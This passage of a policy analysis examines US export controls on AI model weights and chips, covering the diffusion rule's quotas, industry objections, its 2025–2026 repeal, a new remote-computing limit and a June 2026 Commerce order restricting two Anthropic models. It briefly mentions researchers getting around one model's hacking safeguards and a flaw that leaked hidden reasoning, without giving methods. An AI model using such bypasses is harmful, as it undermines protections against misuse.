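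The provider also has some control over what a distiller can learn. If a model refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon, a competitor cannot train on the explanation. The provider can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, which is often better training material than the final answer. These defenses can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

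Distillation therefore reduces the value of protecting weights without eliminating it. It probably helps competitors catch up sooner, which shortens how long stolen weights would give them an advantage. It is much less useful to a terrorist group, which is unlikely to have a large model of its own to improve.

Training methods can also leak separately from the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. RAND considers the methods harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, but it thinks most frontier developers may already be taking the basic precautions.

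In paragraph 14, BIS required sites to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security rating as the weights. But engineers develop and discuss those techniques mainly at laboratories, and laboratories in the United States did not have to meet this condition.

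## Approving data centers and limiting chips abroad

A country that cannot buy or steal the weights of a frontier model can still train its own if it has enough chips. BIS therefore paired the control on weights with limits on the computing power that most countries could import. Even within these limits, a middle-group country could have imported enough chips to train a model above the 10^26 threshold in about two months, so BIS also made approved data center companies promise not to train such models there. American chip and cloud companies objected mostly to this part of the rule.

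### Why chips and weights went together

If the Bureau of Industry and Security had denied an Emirati company the weights of an American model but let it buy 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the company could have trained its own model with 10^26 operations in about a month, given good engineers and enough data. A control on weights alone would have encouraged rich customers to buy chips and train their own models.

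A ban on large clusters abroad would have hurt American developers, because chatbots and other services respond faster when the data center is near the user. BIS also expected the largest clusters to keep growing, since leading developers were increasing the compute used for their biggest models several-fold each year. A fixed limit on chips would soon have blocked ordinary business as well as frontier training. BIS instead let most countries buy moderate amounts of chips, and let companies that accepted its conditions buy much more.

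It measured these amounts in total processing performance (TPP), so that a buyer could not get around a limit by choosing faster chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some slower chips with high performance per unit of area.

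Companies based in the partner destinations could buy any number of chips for use there under License Exception AIA. They had to certify that they would get BIS's permission before renting any company headquartered or located outside those destinations enough computing power to train a controlled model. Once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send BIS the certificate.

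### The routes for everyone else

For the middle group, the license exception that allowed the smallest quantities was Low Processing Performance (LPP). It let a company or university receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, the same figure the White House gave, according to Morrison Foerster. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

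BIS counted subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent company's limit, so a buyer could not multiply its limit by setting up subsidiaries. A smuggler could still have used unrelated front companies. Thirty such companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, although each would have had to send BIS a false certificate through the exporter.

A buyer that wanted more had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, about 49,900 H100s, and would then deny further applications. This allocation was the total for 2025 through 2027. It was the same for every country in the middle group, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. If a government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could as much as double the country's allocation,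 to about 99,800 H100s.

Applicants had to attach a purchase order or a similar contract, and their licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both requirements were sensible, because a speculator could otherwise have reserved much of a country's allocation without buying any chips.

Data center companies could bypass the allocation by becoming validated end users, which BIS vetted in advance. A national validated end user (NVEU) needed separate approval for each country. Its limit in each country was set to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

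An NVEU's chips did not count toward the country allocation, and BIS set no maximum number of NVEUs per country. Five approved companies in India could together have held the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s by 2027. The allocation therefore mainly limited buyers outside the scheme. BIS acknowledged this when it wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify.

### How far behind the frontier

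These limits can be compared with the threshold for weights. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, so 49,900 of them perform about 1.98 × 10^19. The time they need to reach the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, one year's purchases | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
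| NVEU, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Country allocation | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 days |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 days |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

The low-volume exception would have worked as BIS intended. Even a buyer that used its full limit at the start of every year would have needed more than two and a half years to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the model would have been badly out of date by then. The other limits would not have kept anyone below the threshold. A country's allocation would normally have gone to many separate buyers, but a determined government could have put most of it in one cluster.

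The rule did not itself ban companies with ordinary licenses from training controlled models, though BIS could have written a ban into each license. Without such a condition, a Brazilian company could have trained a controlled model in Brazil and kept it on its own servers. The model would then have been in the kind of place where BIS presumed denial for imported weights.

BIS used a different standard for the NVEU limits, setting them at clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit for early 2026 was 1.899 billion TPP, or about 120,000 H100s, so BIS presumably expected a leading developer to need a cluster of that size in early 2025. This was a reasonable guess, since xAI already had a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in late 2024. By the same reasoning, BIS expected this need to reach about 320,000 H100s in early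 2026.

But a cluster that is a year behind does not necessarily produce models that are a year behind. The NVEU limit tripled from early 2025 to early 2026. Suppose frontier clusters also triple in a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate. The frontier then advances by a factor of 3 × 6 = 18 a year. A company with a third of the frontier's hardware but equally good methods would be behind by

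log 3 ÷ log 18 ≈ 0.38 years,

or about four and a half months. It would be a full year behind only if its methods were also a year old. That might well have been the case, given the leading laboratories' unpublished methods, but the quotas did nothing to keep those methods secret.

Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models makes the gap look even smaller. If some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, a single country allocation was enough hardware to train one in under two months. The better argument for the quotas is that a laboratory also needs chips for the many experiments before a successful run and for serving users afterward, and the quotas would have limited that work much more than any one training run.

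### A million chips and three percentages

The largest route was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or a partner destination. A universal validated end user (UVEU) could build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations under a single approval. Instead of a fixed number of chips, it had to observe limits on where it put them. For an American company with computing power equal to a million H100s, they work out as follows:

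| Location | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | 7% | 70,000 |

The company had to keep half a million at home, so if it used its full 25% in the middle group, it could put at most another 250,000 in partner countries. A company from a partner country faced the 25% and 7% limits but not the 50% requirement.

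Oracle, one of the larger American cloud providers, attacked these percentages. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at the company, divides 25 by 7 to get 3.57 and concludes that the rule shrank a market of 143 countries to "three and a half". He warned that most countries stood to receive no chips from UVEUs. The conclusion doesn't follow from the division, because 3.57 is the number of countries in which a company could use its full 7%. The company in the example could instead have put 10,000 H100s in each of 25 countries.

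Glueck's objection to using percentages at all is stronger. A UVEU that added chips in the United States, even for video games, could send more abroad, although the risk in the receiving country had not changed. A UVEU with two million H100s could have put 140,000 in one middle-group country, far more than that country's allocation. The percentages kept most American computing power in the United States or allied countries, but they did not limit the size of any one foreign cluster.

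They also favored big companies. A cloud provider with 200,000 H100s could have put only 14,000 of them in Malaysia, where Oracle had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in October 2024. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) made this point bluntly with the headline "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" on *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, their analysis for the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.

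### What approved companies had to do

The owner of the chips applied for approval, and any other company that operated them needed its own approval. BIS promised to decide on complete UVEU applications within 30 days but set no deadline for NVEU applications, which could also depend on diplomacy. Under one part of the rule, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an NVEU, but another part made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

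Applicants had to disclose business with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed destinations, and could not have ties to military or intelligence users that BIS restricted. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in those destinations. A data center in the Emirates, for example, could not have applied with a cluster that relied on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

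An NVEU had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long the chips took to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the server. This would make it hard to move a whole cluster to another continent while reporting that it was still in place, but it would not reveal who was using the chips.

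All approved data centers had to follow the same BIS security guidelines as sites storing weights, plus some specific to hardware. Each approved company had to have a plan for secure shipping, check the chips on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days. It had to give BIS an inventory of its chips twice a year, and an NVEU had to add a list of customers. A UVEU also had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries. BIS could inspect sites and records, and could revoke the approval of a company that broke the rules.

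The most important promise was that an approved company would not itself train a controlled model outside the partner destinations, "in whole or in part", without BIS's permission. It could still fine-tune a controlled model there, using up to 25% of the original number of training operations. This promise was in addition to the limit on renting out chips to train controlled models for outside customers.

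A cloud company could probably have spotted the larger violations. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, so the customer would have been one of its biggest. Violations would have been harder to spot if a customer trained part of a model with one provider and finished it with another. Each provider would have seen a run below the threshold and would have had to trust the customer's account of the rest.

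Glueck also argued that the security requirements were impossible to meet. FedRAMP High requires data centers to be on US territory or under US jurisdiction, so he concluded that no foreign data center complied. That reading would have defeated the purpose of a scheme for foreign data centers, and BIS surely did not intend it. The guidelines asked for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, which left room to waive the location requirement, but BIS should have said so explicitly. The cost of compliance was a more serious problem. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck 2025) pointed out that commercial data centers had never had a reason to meet a standard written for sensitive government data.

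### Objections to the quotas

The industry began objecting before BIS published the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) complained that the government had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, "without any meaningful input from industry". BIS did not have to ask for comments first, but the lack of consultation made its choices harder to understand. In December, Glueck's *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) described a draft with 20 favored countries, including Poland and Switzerland. BIS dropped both countries before publication without explaining why.

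In formal comments in April 2025, the association called the rule flawed and asked BIS to "rethink" it. The association argued that the controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would harm the American chip industry's long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

Nvidia, which had the most sales at stake, said in a January 2025 statement that the rule would do nothing for US security and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The second claim is true but misleading. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300 and so fell under the worldwide license requirement. But BIS also extended an existing license exception to chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so sellers could have shipped the card almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed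 destinations without applying for a license.

Microsoft accepted much more of the rule. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the security standards and the duties to prevent diversion, but asked the administration to drop the limits on quantity. He wrote that customers in the middle group had begun to worry about whether they could buy enough computing power in the future, and that this would drive them toward Chinese suppliers. He had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centers in Poland.

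This is a company's report of what its customers told it, and it gives no figures for lost sales. But the worry was reasonable. BIS published limits only through 2027, and a data center that a company began planning in 2025 might not open until then. Its customers would need new chips for years afterward without knowing what BIS would allow. The 50% limit would probably have had little effect on Microsoft. Smith wrote that the company would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half in the United States, and that a solid majority of its computing power would stay there.

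Oracle's Glueck claimed a much larger loss, writing in January 2025 that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. He did not show how he got this figure, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule that allowed unlimited sales within the United States and to companies based in 18 of its richest allies and partners.

### Could China have filled the gap?

Microsoft and Oracle both compared AI chips with telecommunications, where Huawei won many foreign markets with cheap equipment that Beijing subsidized. Glueck added a technical argument that he called "Mario's Law", after the video game character. Because chips work in parallel, a buyer can match a cluster of fast chips with a larger number of slow ones. A Chinese supplier could therefore take Nvidia's customers without matching its best chip. He saw DeepSeek's R1 as further evidence, since the company trained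 it on weaker chips than its American rivals were using.

The argument about slower chips holds only if a supplier can make enough of them. The Decoder reports that a later policy paper from Anthropic cites an analysis putting Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That measure already accounts for the use of more, slower chips. In June 2025 Under Secretary Kessler, who had stopped enforcement of the rule a month earlier, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. That is fewer than five country allocations of H100s, and Huawei's chips were slower.

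Lennart Heim, who studied AI chips at RAND, defended the rule in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He argued that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, while controls on manufacturing equipment held back Chinese production. Washington could therefore ask foreign data centers for security commitments they would have refused if they had another supplier. This makes sense for the three years the quotas covered. The argument is weaker for the 2030s, when China may have chips to export and customers may remember that the United States limited their supply.

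The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worried more about this slower reaction. Its *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that middle-group countries might gradually reduce their dependence on the United States, as Western governments have tried to do with China, instead of openly switching sides. These countries could start with Chinese open models, which run on American chips, and change hardware later. Some defenders of chip controls also take the competition for foreign users seriously. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China was "doubling down" on spreading its AI abroad. Chhabra (2025) also said Chinese laboratories were using distillation to make up for a shortage of computing power, which suggests that the chip controls were having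 an effect.

Competition from Chinese chips was thus a weak objection to the quotas in 2025, but it could become a good one later. BIS did not say that it would raise the limits in its yearly reviews if Chinese chips became available abroad. Such a commitment would have addressed much of the industry's concern with little harm to security, because denying a country American chips achieves little if it can buy equivalent ones elsewhere.

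### Smuggling and the case for a worldwide license

Anthropic, which buys large amounts of computing power but doesn't sell chips, was the rule's most prominent defender in the industry. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the company "strongly supports" the rule, called it essential to curbing smuggling, and asked the administration to keep and strengthen it. Like the chip sellers, Anthropic had a commercial interest, since limits on foreign clusters would also hold back potential competitors.

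Before the rule, most companies outside China and the other restricted countries could buy advanced chips without a license. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that this let Chinese buyers get chips through third parties elsewhere. It concludes that the worldwide license requirement, together with a separate rule for chip factories, closed most of the loopholes it had identified. BIS at least learns from a license application who is buying the chips and where they are supposed to go.

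Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is roughly right, smugglers brought in nearly three country allocations' worth of chips that year. Even the low estimate is six times what one buyer could have received in a year under the low-volume exception.

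Glueck dismissed fears of diversion as "unfounded". He wrote that cloud companies own and operate their chips, so they know where the chips are and how customers use them, and that nobody could hide a cluster large enough to train a frontier model because it draws too much power. His argument is persuasive for chips in an Oracle data center, which would be very hard to steal in bulk, but it does not apply to a trading company in Malaysia or Singapore that buys servers and resells them. Detecting a large cluster in China also does not help BIS once the chips are there.

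His argument supports lighter rules for established cloud companies, which BIS partly provided through the UVEU scheme, but not a return to unlicensed sales. Anthropic also wanted stricter terms for the largest foreign sites. In March 2025, it proposed that countries sign anti-smuggling agreements with the US government before hosting certain data centers with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

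Microsoft and Anthropic both wanted secure data centers and better enforcement against smugglers, but they disagreed on whether to limit the quantity of chips exported as well. If diversion to China were the only danger, Microsoft would have the better case, because a large data center that is secure and regularly inspected is no more likely to lose its chips than a small one. But the quotas also addressed two dangers that Smith's post does not discuss: that a country would use its own chips to train a frontier model, and that its government would take over an American company's cluster.

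The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a compromise that kept tiers of countries but treated India, Israel and Poland better, acted more strongly against smuggling, and used access to chips to bargain with countries courted by both Washington and Beijing. It warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development. Malta and India would have fared better under this proposal than under a uniform allocation. But negotiated limits are less predictable than published ones, and Microsoft's customers were already complaining that they could not plan.

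## Withdrawing the rule, 2025 to 2026

BIS stopped the diffusion rule with a press release in May 2025 but did not repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters disagreed about which chip controls still applied. The regulation that repealed the rule restricts chips and rented computing power but leaves model weights without a separate control.

### The announcement of May 13, 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons for the withdrawal. The rule would have "stifled American innovation" by burdening companies with new requirements, and it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Chip companies and foreign governments had been making both complaints since January.

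The second complaint was accurate. Before 2025, a Polish or Swiss company could buy advanced chips without a license, and the rule would have required one for all but small orders. But neither reason has much to do with weights, which the release does not mention and few foreign companies were trying to buy.

Under Secretary Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The agency promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement "in the future", without giving a date for either. Kessler said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had described its goal in much the same way, so the two disagreed mostly about how to achieve it.

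BIS revised the release within days. The first version said that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, while the revised version said that Commerce had announced one. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the revised version to May 16. The change made the withdrawal sound more final but had no legal effect, because BIS still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register to change the regulations.

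BIS also issued three guidance documents on May 13. One listed warning signs of chip smuggling. In another, BIS warned that a company might need a license if it knew its chips would train AI models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. The third concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which BIS presumed Huawei had obtained in violation of US export law. That law forbids anyone to use an item knowing that such a violation has occurred.

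According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, this last position applies to people of any nationality anywhere, even if their only link to the United States is the foreign direct product rule. A company could try to rebut the presumption but would find it difficult. The first version of the press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The revised version only alerts companies to the risks.

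The administration rejected the diffusion rule as too burdensome, yet asserted that a Malaysian company could break American law by using a Chinese chip. BIS had used the same kind of jurisdiction to reach weights trained abroad, and the new leadership evidently did not object to that legal theory, at least when it was applied against Huawei.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could have repealed the rule in May 2025 with a short notice, because it does not have to ask for comments before changing its regulations.

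ECCN 4E091 remained on the control list until November 2026, with a license requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. A laboratory that sent controlled weights to a Brazilian customer would have broken the regulation and had to rely on Kessler's instruction not to enforce it. That instruction gave less protection than a repeal, because officials can change their minds and the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty for an export violation. The risk was mostly theoretical because developers rarely sell their weights. Commerce itself did not use the entry when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, relying instead on a separate power.

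The uncertainty had practical consequences for chip sales. Suppose a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary ordered Nvidia chips. Under a requirement in effect since November 17, 2023, the seller needed a license because the buyer's parent was Chinese. BIS (2026) later explained that the diffusion rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide license requirement. The move made no difference while BIS intended to enforce the worldwide requirement. Once BIS said it would not, companies began asking whether the older requirement had lapsed too, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

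BIS did not answer publicly until Sunday, May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, call the weekend release rare. BIS said the seller still needed a license. As Crowell & Moring (2026) explain, BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and so still applied after the decision not to enforce that rule.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) attributes the hurry to an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened," which began circulating in Washington on May 29. The memo alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Tech Times also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disagreed about whether they had created a loophole.

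BIS's reading is sensible as policy, since no one in the administration had announced plans to let Chinese subsidiaries buy unlimited chips. But an exporter would have struggled to infer it from the press release, because BIS had said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the requirement was now in a paragraph that came from that rule. A one-page notice restoring the 2023 text would have prevented the problem.

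China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. In *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reports that trade lawyers, however, saw the guidance as a clarification of existing law.

Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap. Tom's Hardware reports a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, and suggests the gap could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. American cloud companies were also building large data centers there, so the rise is weak evidence for the claim.

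### Deals with individual governments

The administration negotiated with governments one at a time instead of publishing quotas. Two days after the May announcement, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates presented plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In November 2025, Commerce authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

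A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each authorization covered the equivalent of over 70,000 H100s. Under the diffusion rule, the ordinary allocation for a whole country through 2027 was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. G42 could have received more than that as an approved data center company, but only after meeting published conditions. Negotiated deals let Washington ask each government for something different, such as investment in the United States, but other countries could not know what they would have to offer.

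The administration also created the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. Packages must still comply with export controls.

The program also sets conditions on who owns the models in a package. These ownership conditions determine whose models the government promotes, but not who may hold a copy of the weights, which was the subject of ECCN 4E091. A package could contain an American model that its developer runs on its own machines, or one whose weights the customer stores. Theft is much more likely in the second case, even though the same company owns the model in both.

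### What BIS removed and what it kept

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally repealed the diffusion rule, effective November 19, 2026. It was another interim final rule, so companies again had to comply before BIS had considered their comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS issued the new rule, but according to the agency's press release (BIS 2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The new rule refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

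Gayed (2026) lists the deletions in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the definition of model weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and red flag 28 (the guidance for cloud companies that train models for foreign customers). It also removed the worldwide license requirement for chips, the list of partner destinations, License Exception AIA, the low-volume exception, and the scheme for approved data centers. The security conditions for weights stored abroad depended on License Exception AIA and the data center scheme, so they lost their function too.

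Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) identifies two parts of the rule that survived. License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) lets companies send controlled chips and related items abroad for development and production, for example to a factory that packages them. The foreign direct product rule for chips also still applies worldwide.

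That reach matters because most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Without it, BIS would have had trouble restricting, for example, a Taiwanese-made chip in a German data center that rents computing power to a Chinese company. The administration therefore kept the part of the diffusion rule that its own policy depended on.

### Licenses for five countries

With the worldwide requirement gone, the older license requirements for countries of concern apply again. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

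Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt in these five countries if the seller files reports, which Gayed says are monthly. The diffusion rule also favored some companies based on where they were headquartered, but it extended much of that treatment to companies from the 18 allies and partners. Under the new rule, a German cloud company needs a license to send chips to its data center in Malaysia, while its American competitor does not. Gayed, who welcomes the repeal, says the new rule explicitly favors American companies over foreign ones.

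| Case | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large closed model | License for every destination, with an exception for American and partner companies | No specific control |
| Chips for a company in Poland or Switzerland | License, except for small orders | Ordinarily no license |
| Chips for a company in Brazil | License, except for small orders | License, even for small orders |
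| Chips for an American company's data center in Malaysia | Usually advance approval, with a limit on quantity | No license, but the seller must report |
| Computing power rented to a Chinese company | Restricted mainly if the customer was training a controlled model | License above 12 million TPP, whether for training or running models |

The rule's withdrawal left Brazil worse off. Under the diffusion rule, a Brazilian university could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and now it needs a license for even one server. Poland and Switzerland, whose ministers had objected most strongly to their placement on the 2025 list, can again buy chips freely.

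The administration had objected to giving countries second-tier status but has now given five countries that status. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a downgrade in the export control system. Still, the new list is easier to defend than the old one. BIS no longer restricts well over a hundred countries to catch smuggling through a few. It also gives diversion as its only reason for listing a country, whereas the 2025 criteria included a vague test of each country's "ecosystem" as well. But BIS has not said what a country must do to get off the new list.

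### A limit on rented computing power

The largest addition is a control on remote computing. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, wherever it is, if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed destinations. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760.

BIS reviews applications case by case. The limit applies to a single data center, or to several together if they are linked to share work and data. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a license then. The control also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

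At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, the old weights threshold, so no Chinese company could train a model of that size within the limit. But they could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months. Like the weights threshold, the limit will loosen as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 760 H100s will be able to do in late 2027 what took about 4,500 a year earlier.

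The new limit is much better designed than the diffusion rule's controls on cloud training in one respect, because a provider knows how many chips it rents out. The earlier controls depended on whether a customer's model would take more than 10^26 operations in total to train, which a provider could not check if the customer did part of the training elsewhere. The provider still has to find out who owns the customer, and BIS requires it to look for indirect Chinese ownership.

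A larger weakness is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. However, the same chips can train a language model, and a provider that rents out whole servers may have no way to tell which one its customer is working on.

Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its controls. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable" and advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns with the agency.

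Public reaction focused on China. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), written for CSIS, presents the rule as a restriction on China's remote access to computing power and considers its implications for industry. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. News coverage sometimes misstated the rule's scope. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the control as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but the rule is aimed at data centers elsewhere that serve companies from those countries.

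### No reason for dropping the control on weights

In the summary and background of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives no reason for ending the control on weights. It says that it had never enforced the diffusion rule and was formalizing a decision it announced in May 2025. That announcement did not discuss weights either.

BIS could have pointed out, with good reason, that the 10^26 threshold had lost much of its meaning by late 2026 and that the license requirement did nothing about the copies laboratories kept in the United States. But these are arguments for repairing or replacing the control, and BIS would have had to explain why it did neither.

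The omission is odd given the dangers BIS cites in the same document. BIS restricts computing power because an adversary could use it "to train and run advanced SI models" that support military and intelligence work. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The 800-gigabyte file of a model with 400 billion weights fits in the memory of ten H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. If each copy runs on 16 chips, to leave room for users' requests, a Chinese company that had the weights could run 47 copies at once and stay within the new limit.

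Some general export controls still apply to weights. A developer needs a license to send them to a weapons program, a foreign military intelligence service or a company on BIS's trade blacklist, such as Huawei. It most likely doesn't need one to send them to an ordinary company in Brazil, and the same may be true for many companies in China. American developers have strong commercial reasons not to hand over their best weights, and several refuse to serve Chinese companies. Since the repeal, developers have mainly made these decisions themselves, unless Commerce intervenes in a particular case.

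## Controlling a model without a rule: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, while the diffusion rule was still formally in effect but unenforced, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive two of the company's newest models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Commerce had good legal grounds for restricting the models' weights but much weaker grounds for restricting ordinary use of the models, which was what worried officials.

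### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a license to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude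 Mythos 5* adds that the company could apply for licenses through BIS's usual website and the order would last until BIS changed or rescinded it in another letter.

American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

Talks began at once. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says that Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

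On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, did not change, so for the next four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work without a license on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5.

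Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

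### What the government and Anthropic said

The dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

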